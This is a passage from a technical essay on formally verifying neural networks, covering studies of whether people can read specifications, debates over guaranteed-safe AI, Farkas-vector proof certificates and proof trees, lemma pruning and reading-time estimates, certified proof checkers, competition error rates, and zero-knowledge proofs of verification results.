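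A more general approach is to verify the program's code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 C programs for which they already knew the right answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, readers of a guarantee should check whether it mentions a number format. If it doesn't, the theorem is probably about an idealised network.

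### Can people read specifications?

Researchers who use formal languages often call them easy for people to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) reviewed 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. None of the papers had tested it on anyone other than their authors.

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification might require the robot to always avoid certain squares and to reach the flag by a certain time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win (a "valid" specification), whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time on average.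 Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Translating the formulas into English made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English. Most of their answers were right on valid specifications but wrong on specifications that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better overall but were just as confident when they were wrong.

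In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. One group only read the specifications. The others had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid", and some got feedback on whether their routes obeyed the specification. Accuracy was 62% for the readers and 66% to 67% for those who drew routes. The difference was not significant, and drawing took about twice as long. One participant described a promising strategy, which was to imagine that the robot was suicidal and trying to get caught.

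Programmers have the same trouble with specifications in a language they use every day. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short statements, written by language models, about what a function should return. The programmers judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. One flawed statement concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The statement skips all pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing an item with itself, so it fails on a list that contains the same number twice. Explanations in English did not help overall, and inaccurate ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation.

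*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more encouraging. People with no training in logic used an interactive tool to write formal queries about how a driving agent behaves, and they generally understood the results. Some still ignored constraints or confused "behind" with "in front of". Their task was also easier than judging everything a specification allows, because looking at behaviour that matches a query takes less imagination.

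None of these participants read a specification for a neural network, and Property 3, with its five ranges, is simpler than most of the formulas they saw. But the typical mistake in these experiments was to overlook a case where the formal statement differs from what was intended, and the missing headings near −π are such a case. Hurley and colleagues propose that software could find edge cases and show them to the reader. For a network, these could include inputs just outside the allowed set and the worst outputs that the specification accepts. An engineer who saw an almost head-on intruder marked "not covered" could object without understanding the formula.

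### Statements about the wider world

People who want a guarantee usually care more about consequences, such as whether aircraft collide, than about a network's scores. Some researchers hope to prove statements about consequences directly. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI with general abilities. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework that combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification within the model.

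Critics object that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the things that matter most. One proposed guarantee is that the risk of harm from a DNA sequence stays below a set limit. To prove this for a new virus, the critics argue, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body with about 36 trillion cells, possibly over years, and would first need detailed measurements of that body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The critics also note that before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used verification software to rule out certain internal faults in its code, but had no proof that it would land safely. Even a perfect proof about a machine's design would not show that the physical machine matches the design.

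Defenders reply that much narrower statements would be enough. A DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will not make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, and a computer chip with a proof that it stops working after a certain date. Neither proof requires a model of the human body. These statements are also much easier to read, because an expert can go through the list of pathogens and look for omissions.

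The reply works as a defence of formal verification, but it gives up part of the original aim because the proof doesn't limit the total risk of harm. A synthesiser that refuses every listed sequence might still make a dangerous new one. Someone also has to argue separately, from ordinary evidence, that the list is good enough and that nobody has tampered with the machine. The proof about the car in the crosswind handles this well because its assumptions about the wind and the sensor are part of the statement, so an engineer can measure the gusts on a real road to check whether the theorem applies there.

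## What a certificate contains and how long it is

The certificate should give a person who has accepted the specification a reason to believe that the network satisfies it. For the small network, the whole certificate for the question of whether the output can be −2 or less fits on a page. Isac and colleagues use this example throughout their paper on PICID, and the construction below follows theirs.

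### The query as equations and bounds

A verifier starts by naming every quantity in the network. To i1, i2, i3, f1, f2 and o, it adds b1 and b2 for the numbers that go into the two ReLUs, and a1 and a2 for the amount by which each ReLU's output exceeds its input. Five equations connect these ten variables:

1. i1 − i2 − b1 = 0
2. 2·i2 + i3 − b2 = 0
3. f2 − f1 − o = 0
4. f1 − b1 − a1 = 0
5. f2 − b2 − a2 = 0

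The rest of the query is mostly bounds. Each input lies between 0 and 1. The output o is at most −2, because the verifier searches for a violation. f1, f2, a1 and a2 are at least 0, since a ReLU's output is never negative and never smaller than its input.

These equations and bounds do not describe the ReLUs completely. They allow a solution in which all three inputs are 0, b1 is 0, f1 is 2 and o is −2. The real network cannot produce these values, because ReLU(0) is 0. A case split rules out such solutions. If the first ReLU is active, its output equals its input, so a1 is 0. If it is inactive, f1 is 0. The verifier introduces a1 and a2 so that each case only tightens some bounds and leaves the equations unchanged.

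### The Farkas lemma

In each case, the verifier has to show that a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever this is true, there is simple evidence for it, consisting of one number for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its number and adding the results gives a new equation with 0 on the right, which every solution of the original equations must satisfy. If the left side is negative for all values within the bounds, there is no solution.

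Finding the largest possible value of the left side is easy. A variable with a positive coefficient contributes most at its upper bound, and a variable with a negative coefficient contributes most at its lower bound. In the form that verifiers use, the lemma concerns equations A·x = 0 with bounds l ≤ x ≤ u. These have no solution if and only if there is a list of multipliers w, one for each equation, for which the combined left side c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ satisfies

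(sum of cⱼ·uⱼ over all positive cⱼ) + (sum of cⱼ·lⱼ over all negative cⱼ) < 0.

The list w is the Farkas vector. It needs no separate multipliers for the bounds, because the coefficients determine which bounds matter and by how much.

The argument above proves the "if" half of the lemma, which is all a reader needs to trust a vector. The "only if" half matters to people who build verifiers, because it guarantees that whenever the linear constraints contradict each other, some vector proves it. Many verifiers solve linear programs with the simplex algorithm, which repeatedly adds multiples of equations to one another. If a verifier keeps track of these multiples, it has the Farkas vector when it reaches a contradiction.

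### The two cases of the small network

Suppose first that the first ReLU is active, so a1 is at most 0. PICID's certificate gives the Farkas vector (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) for this case:

| Equation | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | i1 − i2 − b1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2·i2 − i3 + b2 |
| 3 | −1 | −f2 + f1 + o |
| 4 | −1 | −f1 + b1 + a1 |
| 5 | 1 | f2 − b2 − a2 |
| Sum | | i1 − 3·i2 − i3 + a1 − a2 + o |

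The sum must equal 0. But i1 is at most 1, a1 is at most 0 and o is at most −2, while i2, i3 and a2 are at least 0 and have negative coefficients. The sum is therefore at most 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 − 0 − 2 = −1, a contradiction.

If the first ReLU is inactive, f1 is at most 0, and the vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) is enough. It gives −f2 + f1 + o = 0. The left side is at most −0 + 0 − 2 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. One of the two cases must hold, so no allowed input makes the output −2 or less.

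Written out for the checker Carcara, this proof has 18 assumptions and 17 steps. The assumptions are the five equations, eleven bounds and the definitions of the two ReLUs. Six of the steps serve only to prove that the second ReLU is always active, a fact neither case uses.

### The proof a person would find

The human proof given earlier takes one line: f2 is at least 0 and f1 is at most 1, so o is at least −1.

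PICID's vector for the active case combines five equations and six bounds. If any one of these eleven constraints were removed, the rest would no longer contradict each other. But the vector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0) gives a shorter combination, with three equations and five bounds. It yields i1 − i2 − f2 + a1 + o = 0, whose left side is also at most −1. The shorter combination uses the fact that f2 is never negative, as a person would, whereas PICID's uses the equations and bounds that link f2 to the inputs i2 and i3.

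A linear programming algorithm stops at the first contradiction it finds, whether or not people would find it easy to follow. The difference between the two vectors is harmless here, since anyone can check either one in a minute or two. It matters more in a certificate with thousands of vectors, where a reader cannot tell whether a combination is long because of something complicated about the network or only because of the path the algorithm happened to take.

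### Bound-tightening lemmas

Much of a verifier's work consists of narrowing the ranges of variables, and the shorter vector shows how a narrowing step enters a certificate. With the first ReLU active, a verifier could reason as follows:

- Equation 1 says that b1 = i1 − i2, so b1 is at most 1.
- Equation 4 says that f1 = b1 + a1, and a1 is at most 0, so f1 is at most 1.
- Equation 3 says that o = f2 − f1, so o is at least −1, which contradicts the bound of −2.

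In the method that Isac and colleagues published in 2022, the verifier stores two vectors for each variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one that justifies its upper bound. At each step it combines the vectors for the bounds it has just used. The three steps above produce the vector (1, 0, −1, −1, 0), and the verifier keeps no separate record of the intermediate bounds on b1 and f1. Because a simplex run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, storing only the combined vectors saves a lot of memory. But it also discards the steps, which a person could have followed one at a time, and leaves only a list of numbers.

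Some tightening steps cannot go into a Farkas vector because they depend on the bend in the ReLU. For example, even without a case split, equation 1 shows that b1 is at most 1, and the ReLU then implies that f1 is at most 1 as well. No combination of the five equations proves the bound on f1, since the false solution with f1 = 2 satisfies all of them. The verifier must record this step separately, as a bound-tightening lemma. The lemma contains the starting bound, a Farkas vector proving it, the new bound, and the rule used to derive the new bound from the starting one.

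The 2022 method has five such rules for a ReLU with input b and output f:

- If f has a positive lower bound, b has the same lower bound.
- If b has a positive lower bound, f has the same lower bound.
- Any upper bound on f is also an upper bound on b.
- If b cannot be positive, f is at most 0.
- If b has a positive upper bound, f has the same upper bound.

A reader can confirm each rule by looking at the graph of the function. The rules are part of the trusted base because the checker accepts any lemma that applies one of them correctly.

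The last rule turns the one-line human proof into a valid certificate. The certificate's only lemma uses the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to show that b1 is at most 1, and the rule then gives the same bound for f1. The vector (0, 0, −1, 0, 0) completes the proof, because −f2 + f1 + o is at most −0 + 1 − 2 = −1. The format therefore allows a verifier to produce the proof that a person would prefer.

Researchers usually measure a certificate's length by counting its vectors, including those for lemmas and those for final cases. Once PICID has dropped the unused steps about the second ReLU, the human proof and the case-split proof have two vectors each, but the human proof has two nonzero multipliers and the case-split proof has six. The number of vectors is a reasonable guide to how much work a checker does, but a poor guide to how hard the proof is to understand.

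### Proof trees

Most queries need more than one case split, and the splits form a tree. Isac and colleagues introduced the proof tree in 2022 to record them. The root stands for the whole query. Wherever the verifier split on a ReLU, the tree branches in two. Each branch inherits the bounds above it and adds the bounds for one phase of that ReLU. Lemmas can appear at any point and apply to everything below. Each leaf, where a branch ends, holds either a Farkas vector or the name of a variable whose lower bound is already above its upper bound.

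They illustrate this with a network that has two ReLUs in a row. The first receives x1 − x2, where x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between −1 and 1. The second receives −2 times the first one's output, and its own output is the output of the network. The query asks whether this can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Their tree has two splits and three leaves:

- The first ReLU cannot be inactive, because x1 − x2 is at least 1.
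- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second one's input must be at least 0, but it is at most −2.

A person would say that the first ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the second never receives a positive one and the output is always 0. The fourth rule in the list above would have captured this in one lemma, without splits. The published tree is correct, but it makes it hard to see why the answer is UNSAT.

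The trees for ACAS Xu are far larger. The 2022 experiments produced certificates for 113 ACAS Xu queries, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total, or an average of about 12,900 per query. Recording the certificates added only 5.7% to the verifier's running time on average.

Other kinds of certificate also grow with the number of cases. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalizes neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, accepts certificates that list a range and linear bounds for each unit of the network. When one list is too rough to prove the property, the certificate divides the allowed inputs into regions and gives a separate list for each. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of regions.

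### The length of a single leaf

The evidence at one leaf needs only a limited number of constraints. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that if a set of linear constraints on d variables has no solution, then some Farkas certificate uses at most d + 1 of them. Each bound and each equation counts as one constraint.

When d = 1, if a list of conditions of the form "x is at most 3" or "x is at least 5" has no solution, then some upper limit lies below some lower limit, and those two conditions already contradict each other. In a plane, three conditions are always enough to show the contradiction. For the general proof, Gokavarapu treats the multipliers as unknowns. They must make the coefficient of each of the d variables cancel, which gives d equations, and one more equation fixes their overall scale. A linear program with d + 1 equations has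 an optimal solution at a corner of the set of possible solutions, where at most d + 1 of the unknowns are nonzero.

Here d is the number of variables in the verifier's equations, not the number of inputs to the network. For the small network, d is 10. PICID's vector for the active case uses 11 constraints, the most that the theorem would ever require, and the alternative uses 8. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs with three variables each, so d is 910 and one leaf may need as many as 911 constraints. A reader could hardly keep track of a contradiction among that many, and the theorem limits only the size of each leaf, not the number of leaves.

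Getting below the limit is difficult. A set of constraints is an irreducible infeasible subsystem if it has no solution but removing any one constraint would give it one. Both PICID's 11 constraints and the 8 in the shorter combination have this property, so removing constraints one at a time may not lead to the smallest set. Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, proved that the smallest irreducible infeasible subsystem is very hard to find, even approximately.

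Gokavarapu also requires every multiplier to be a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so that a checker can calculate without rounding. For a contradiction, the verifier can multiply the list by a common denominator to turn the fractions into integers, divide out any common factor, and store only the nonzero entries. Similar lists can prove an inequality. In one of Gokavarapu's examples, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, z1 is ReLU(x1 − 3/4), z2 is ReLU(x2 − 3/4), and the claim is that z1 + z2 never exceeds 1/2. Between 0 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x − 3/4) never rises above the line x/4, so z1 is at most x1/4 and z2 is at most x2/4. Adding one quarter of x1 ≤ 1 and one quarter of x2 ≤ 1 to these two inequalities gives the claim. The certificate is the list (1/4, 1/4, 1, 1), and it covers all four combinations of phases without a split. A person can read it easily, partly because the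 network is tiny and partly because the line was a good choice.

### Removing lemmas that the proof does not need

A verifier records lemmas as it runs, before it is clear which ones will be needed. In November 2025, Isac and colleagues showed that most of these lemmas are unnecessary and developed a two-stage method for removing them.

The first stage, dependency analysis, works backwards from the leaves. For each variable in a leaf's combined equation, the sign of the coefficient shows whether the contradiction uses the upper or the lower bound. If that bound came from a lemma, the program keeps the lemma and examines the lemma's own vector in the same way. It considers only lemmas that the verifier learned earlier, so the analysis cannot loop. The program can then delete any lemma it never reached. In the small network, this removes the lemma that the second ReLU is always active, which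 amounts to the upper bound a2 ≤ 0, because the active case uses only the lower bound on a2 and the inactive case does not involve a2.

The second stage removes lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In the human proof of the small network, for example, the lemma f1 ≤ 1 brings the left side down to at most −1, though any negative number would be enough. Suppose the query had come with its own rough bound, f1 ≤ 1.8. The lemma's contribution is the 0.8 by which it tightens this bound. Without the lemma, the left side would be at most −0 + 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed. If the rough bound had been 2.5, the left side could have reached 0.5, and the lemma would have been needed.

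When a vector depends on several lemmas, the program removes those with the smallest contributions first and stops before the contradiction would fail. This removes as many lemmas as possible from that vector. (In the published pseudocode, the total may rise to exactly zero. That is acceptable when the vector proves a lemma, but at a leaf it proves nothing, and a checker should reject it.)

The best choice for one vector is not always best for the whole certificate. Suppose a vector has 1 to spare and uses two lemmas with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. The program can remove only one of them, and would choose the first. But if another part of the proof needs that lemma, removing it here doesn't shorten the certificate, while removing the second might. Isac and colleagues therefore have the program skip lemmas already in use elsewhere. They also tried removing the lemmas with the most dependencies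 first, with similar results on most benchmarks.

The method was tested on six sets of queries. The table gives the average number of vectors in the certificates for UNSAT answers, before removal and after both stages. The last column gives the estimated time a person would need to check the shortened version at one minute per vector.

| Benchmark | Hidden units per network | Vectors before | Vectors after | Reduction | Hours to read |
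|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 82% | 880 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 69% | 850 |
| MaxLeaky (types of wine) | 112 | 55,343 | 34,853 | 37% | 580 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 82% | 170 |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 82% | 150 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 69% | 130 |

Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, it cut the average to 59,231 vectors, and the second stage removed about 6,300 more. Every leaf has to stay, so the two stages removed only lemmas. At least four fifths of the vectors in the original ACAS Xu certificates therefore recorded steps that the proof did not need.

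The averages probably understate the length of a typical certificate, because they include only queries that every version of the program finished. On ACAS Xu, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries, which presumably include many with the longest proofs. With dependency analysis, the program never ran out of memory and proved UNSAT for 107 queries instead of 82.

PICID uses the same analysis to keep the tree itself small. When it reaches a contradiction after twelve splits, for example, it works out which of the twelve phases the contradiction depends on. If there are only three, it records that those three cannot occur together and can skip any other branch that contains them all. One short statement can replace many leaves, which also makes the verifier faster.

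### Reading time

Reading an average ACAS Xu certificate would take 880 hours, which is the 110 working days mentioned earlier. If no lemmas were removed, it would take about 5,030 hours. Even for the robot navigation networks, which have only 32 ReLUs, reading the certificate for each query would take more than three working weeks.

One minute per vector is about right for the active case of the small network, which has five equations, but it is probably too short for ACAS Xu. An ACAS Xu vector has a multiplier for each of about 605 equations, which together contain 13,000 weights. If no multiplier were zero, the reader would have to do 13,000 multiplications, which would take more than three and a half hours at one per second. Many vectors are much sparser, and Isac and colleagues suspect that their method tends to keep the sparser ones, because checking time on ACAS Xu fell even more than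 the number of vectors did. Even so, the true reading time is probably well above 880 hours. A computer checks the same certificate in about eight seconds, down from 66.

The method saves memory and makes checking faster, as its developers intended. They did not design it to make certificates readable, and removing more vectors in the same way would not achieve that. To make an ACAS Xu certificate short enough for a person to get through in one working day, the method would have to remove more than 99% of the remaining vectors, but many of these belong to leaves and cannot be removed. It also keeps each Farkas vector as the verifier produced it, so it would never replace PICID's vector for the active case with the shorter one. Isac and colleagues list changing the vectors as a direction for future work.

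The remaining lemmas are also of little use for an outline survey, in which a person reads a few meaningful lemmas and leaves the details to a machine. Each one bounds the input or output of a single ReLU, often only for one branch of the tree. "f1 is at most 1" is also such a bound, but it is meaningful because f1 depends only on the difference between two inputs that the reader knows. A unit in the fourth hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network combines the outputs of 50 others, and nobody has said what it represents. An engineer could confirm that it stays below 0.27 whenever nine other ReLUs are in particular phases, but could not compare that bound with how an aircraft should turn.

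## Having a machine check the certificate

In a checker survey, a machine checks the certificate, so people need to examine only the specification and the checker. This is worthwhile if verifiers make mistakes that a checker would catch, and the competition results suggest that they do.

### Errors in verifiers

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, scored the same answers under two rules. Under the strict rule, an input submitted as a violation counted only if the network's outputs violated the specification, with no tolerance, when the organisers re-ran it. Under the lenient rule, it also counted if the outputs missed a violation by no more than 0.000001. The organisers tried both rules because some inputs violated the specification on one machine but not on another.

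The strict rule produced 62 incorrect results and the lenient rule 495. These totals include SAT answers without a valid violating input. The additional 433 under the lenient rule are all UNSAT answers. SobolBox, which reports UNSAT based on samples, gave 382 of them, and four verifiers with more conventional methods gave the other 51.

Nobody can tell from the scores how many of those 51 answers were wrong. Ladner and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that a tolerance changes the question, so one tool could correctly prove that no violation exists while another received credit for a near miss. A valid certificate would settle the dispute, at least for the idealised network that calculates with real numbers.

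Other wrong UNSAT answers may never be discovered. The designers of ViT, a benchmark of image-recognition networks, removed most queries for which a search had found a violating input. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, addresses this problem with 100 networks built from logic puzzles whose answers its designer knew in advance, half SAT and half UNSAT. However, it can expose only bugs that affect networks of this artificial kind. Outsiders also cannot inspect the code of every verifier. PyRAT, which came third in both years, is closed source.

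### A checker with its own proof

The certificates that Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2022 came with a checker written in C++. It used floating-point arithmetic, and nobody had proved its code correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new checker, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can prove a theorem about a program and then run that same program.

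The checker starts at the root of the proof tree with the query's equations, bounds and list of ReLUs. At each case split, it does the following:

1. It confirms that the split concerns a ReLU in the query.
2. It tightens the bounds in each of the two branches to match that branch's phase.
3. It checks each branch with its new bounds.

A split in this format always has two branches, so a certificate cannot leave out a case. The checker also accepts splits on the value of a single variable, with x ≤ k in one branch and x ≥ k in the other.

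At a leaf, the checker combines the equations using the Farkas vector and tests whether the bounds force the total below zero. In the active case of the small network, the vector (1, −1, −1, −1, 1) gives a total of at most −1, so the checker accepts the vector. If the verifier had written 0 as the last multiplier, the total could have reached 2 and the checker would have rejected the certificate. The published code for going through the tree and updating the bounds is 25 lines long, not counting the functions it calls for the arithmetic.

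The soundness theorem states that if the checker accepts a certificate, no set of values satisfies all of the query's equations, bounds and ReLUs. A person can follow the main idea of its proof. Suppose the query had a solution. At each split, the ReLU's input in that solution is either negative, which makes the output 0, or at least 0, which makes the output equal to the input. The solution therefore satisfies the bounds of at least one branch, and one can follow it down the tree to a leaf. There the combined equation would have to equal 0 for the solution, but the checker has confirmed that it is negative. The same argument works for a tree of any size, including one with 13,000 leaves.

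Imandra checked this proof in full detail. The part about Farkas vectors alone takes nearly 200 lines. The theorem also relies on the checker's exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors. In floating-point arithmetic, a total of −0.0000000001 might be a real contradiction or only a rounding error.

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on certificates from Marabou, the verifier PICID is based on, for two neural networks. One network has 137 ReLUs and predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The other has 32 ReLUs and steers a robot. Marabou produced 293 certificates for the first network and 213 for the second. The researchers ran the checker only on certificates under 5 megabytes, 276 for the first network and 180 for the second, and it accepted them all.

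| Average time per query | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou needed to find the proof. For the vehicle network, it took about 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to the exact arithmetic and their use of simple lists, which are convenient for proofs but slow to search. They expect other data structures to help.

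The soundness theorem also does not cover Marabou's bound-tightening lemmas for ReLUs, which Desmartin and colleagues turned off for their experiment. Their checker includes code to handle these lemmas, but they have not proved that code sound. Verifiers rely on such lemmas for larger networks, and the lemmas made up most of the original ACAS Xu certificates. The missing proof does not look especially difficult, because the rules are simple. Until someone completes it, the theorem does not apply to certificates like those for ACAS Xu.

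### Certificates in a standard format

PICID's certificates do include these lemmas. PICID writes the certificates in Alethe, a standard format that general-purpose logic solvers also use, and a separate checker, Carcara, reads them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic but, unlike the Imandra checker, has not been proved sound. Other software can translate Alethe proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle, so someone who distrusts Carcara has another option.

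Alethe requires more detail than Marabou's own format. For the active case of the small network, PICID lists a multiplier for each of the five equations and six bounds. The multiplier is 3 for the bound i2 ≥ 0 and 1 for each of the other bounds. Carcara adds 3 × (i2 − 0), 1 × (1 − i1) and so on to the combined equation. None of these added terms can be negative, so the total should be at least 0. But all the variables cancel, leaving −1. Carcara doesn't have to work out which bounds the argument needs, because the certificate lists them.

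PICID tests each Farkas vector before writing it down. If a vector fails, usually because of rounding, PICID marks that step as a hole, meaning it has no proof. Carcara then checks everything else and reports that the proof has gaps.

Isac and colleagues evaluated PICID on four benchmarks. The table shows what happened to its UNSAT answers when it ran in parallel on 16 processor cores. The networks in MNIST_FC classify handwritten digits and have 512 or 1,024 ReLUs each.

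| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with gaps | Invalid proof | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| CERSYVE (control systems) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentences) | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC (digits) | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 598 | 527 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 54 |

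Isac and colleagues report that PICID generated valid proofs in over 99% of cases. That percentage covers only the 532 checks that finished, of which 527 succeeded. The figure falls to 88% if all 598 UNSAT answers are counted. Most of the shortfall comes from the 54 queries that PICID settled during preprocessing, when it simplifies the query before the search begins. PICID does not record proofs for this stage, so the network's owner has no proof to check for those answers, though they may all be correct.

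The failures are concentrated in CERSYVE, where four of the ten UNSAT answers lacked a complete, valid proof. For one query, PICID wrongly answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a violating input, and the gaps in PICID's certificate marked the cases where the error could have occurred. Carcara also rejected the proofs for two queries that only PICID had answered. An answer with an invalid proof may still be correct, but the owner should not rely on it, and without certificates it would have looked as trustworthy as the others.

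The certificates take a long time to produce. With 16 cores and up to 90 minutes per query, PICID solved 155 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, while the leading competition tools solve each query in under two minutes. PICID does not use those tools' fast approximate methods, because proofs for such methods are difficult to produce. Checking is also slow. On a single core, Carcara took an average of 17 minutes per ACAS Xu certificate, compared with about 10 minutes for PICID to find an UNSAT answer. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel search makes the certificates longer, because the 16 processes do not share the information they derive. When PICID ran without parallel search, the average check took about 8 minutes.

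### Shorter certificates and larger checkers

NeuralSAT also produces certificates, and it performs much closer to the leading tools. It came second in the 2025 competition and fourth in 2026, although the 2026 organisers listed 94 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid violating input. When Isac and colleagues ran it on their 180 ACAS Xu queries, it answered all of them, averaging 76 seconds per UNSAT answer.

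NeuralSAT answered UNSAT on 135 queries. Its checker accepted the proofs for 58 of them and could not finish checking the proofs for 22, and the other 55 had no proof. PICID answered UNSAT on only 110 queries, but 98 of those answers had valid proofs. NeuralSAT's checker took an average of 47 minutes per certificate. Isac and colleagues made this comparison to evaluate their own tool, and technical problems kept them from obtaining NeuralSAT certificates for the other three benchmarks, so the result may not hold more widely.

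NeuralSAT's checker is slow because the compact certificates leave out many details, which the checker has to reconstruct by repeatedly calling a mixed-integer programming solver. The solver is a large program that optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints and either-or choices, such as whether a ReLU is active. It uses floating-point arithmetic, so the checker can make the same kinds of rounding errors as the verifier. An accepted NeuralSAT certificate is still useful evidence, but weaker than one that Carcara has accepted.

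A certificate can always be shorter if the checker does more work. In the extreme case, the certificate is empty and the checker is a second verifier that solves the query from scratch. A person who wants to survey the checker should therefore prefer a long, detailed certificate and a checker that only adds and compares numbers.

### Proving the verifier correct

Proving the verifier itself sound would make certificates unnecessary. Desmartin and colleagues consider this close to infeasible for a mature verifier such as Marabou, which is large and complex. Researchers have instead written new verifiers that are simple enough to prove correct, or have proved part of an existing one correct.

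Rocq-NN-Roll, which Aleksandrov, Jackisch and Völlinger presented in 2026, is a complete verifier written and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq. It can handle properties that compare several runs of a network, such as whether an output can fall when an input rises. According to Isac and colleagues, however, it works only for networks with a few neurons.

The formally verified robustness certifier that Murray examined can handle much larger networks because it covers only one kind of property and uses a rough bound. But its soundness proof applies to real-number arithmetic, so Murray could still find false guarantees for networks running in floating-point arithmetic.

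TorchLean, the formalisation of neural networks in Lean, lets an outside program calculate the ranges for each unit by any method, then checks them with code in Lean. It also uses one definition of the network both for running it and for proving theorems about it, so the network that runs is less likely to differ from the one the theorems describe.

VERAPAK is a verifier with a proof for one of its parts. It divides the allowed inputs into boxes, passes each box to an outside verifier, and divides the box further if the answer is "unknown". If the dividing code lost a box, the inputs inside it would go unchecked, and the guarantee could be false even if every other part worked. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) models this step in Dafny, a programming language with automated proof support, and proves that it loses no part of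 the original box and that the process eventually stops. For example, cutting a 10-by-8 rectangle into four along each side gives 16 smaller rectangles that exactly fill the original.

The theorem assumes that the outside verifier's answers are correct. The theorem applies to the Dafny model, which uses real numbers, while VERAPAK itself is written in Python and uses floating-point numbers. Davis and colleagues could not verify the Python code directly because it depends on a numerical library that existing proof tools cannot handle. Instead, they generated many test inputs and checked whether the Python results had the properties proved for the model.

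A program can follow the published algorithm and still depart from the theorem because of rounding. If it uses ordinary double-precision arithmetic to cut the interval from 0 to 1 into ten pieces, one piece ends at 0.6 and the next starts at 0.6000000000000001. These pieces leave a gap, although by the theorem they should fill the interval exactly. The gap is harmless because no double-precision number lies inside it, but that doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

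### Cryptographic proofs

An ordinary certificate contains the network's weights in its equations, so a company that wants to keep the weights secret cannot show the certificate to a regulator. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Isac and colleagues mention one system that uses such proofs to show that a verification result is correct without disclosing the weights.

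Many schemes of this kind work roughly as follows. The company first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the check in private and encodes every step of the calculation in polynomials. Two particular polynomials are identical if and only if every step is correct. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the regulator picks a point at random and the company must show that the polynomials agree there. If the degree is a billion and there are 10³⁸ points to choose from, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10²⁹ chance of passing. Further cryptography prevents the company from changing the polynomials after it learns the point.

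In the most compact schemes, the regulator can check the proof in well under a second even if the original check took hours, although the company has to do far more work than an ordinary check requires. The proof is short, but it hides the case splits and lemmas as well as the weights, so even an expert with unlimited time could not learn from it why the network satisfies the specification.

The regulator is still in a better position than the colleagues of Tymoczko's Martian mathematician, who accept results because "Simon says". People can understand the mathematical reason a false claim would almost certainly fail. But they must still trust the cryptographic assumptions and the software that turned the check into polynomials, and they need some assurance that the network in use is the one the company committed to.

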